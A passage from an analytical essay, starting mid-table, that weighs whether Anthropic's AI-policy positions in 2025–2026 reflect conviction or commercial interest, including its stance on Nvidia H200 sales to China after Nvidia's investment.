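| Did not press for the stronger state rules of 2025 | Fits only if it doubted the rules would work | Fits | Fits badly |
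| Opposed H200 sales soon after Nvidia agreed to invest | Fits | Fits in part | Fits badly |
| Called for a slowdown in September 2026 | Fits | Fits badly | Fits badly |
| Asked for a waiting period in November 2026 | Fits | Fits badly | Fits |

On 19 November 2025 Microsoft announced a deal in which Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025). Thirteen days later Chhabra asked the Senate to keep Nvidia's H200 out of China. This risked offending a new investor and important supplier, but the risk turned out to be small, since Nvidia bought more Anthropic shares in the private placement a year later. Anthropic also stood to benefit from keeping the H200 from Chinese rivals, so commercial interest also partly explains the testimony.

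Conviction best explains the later evidence, and commercial interest best explains the compromises. Most plausibly, Anthropic's leaders sincerely fear both that authoritarian states will lead in AI and that humans will lose control of it, but will rarely act on either fear if doing so would make the company lose its place at the frontier. This explains why they ask for laws that bind every developer and avoid large sacrifices of their own. Political feasibility probably helps explain the modest requests of 2025, but Amodei gave it as a reason only afterwards, when it also excused him for not having asked for more.

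Anthropic's private actions would be better evidence than its essays, because an essay has little effect on its business if Congress ignores it. The October draft bill that reportedly would have overridden state laws is evidence of this kind, and it supports the commercial-interest explanation. If the new Congress that meets in January 2027 takes up a waiting period, that will be a clearer test. Anthropic would then have to decide whether to lobby for the full 60 to 90 days while it answers to shareholders and has $70 billion in computing bills due within the year.
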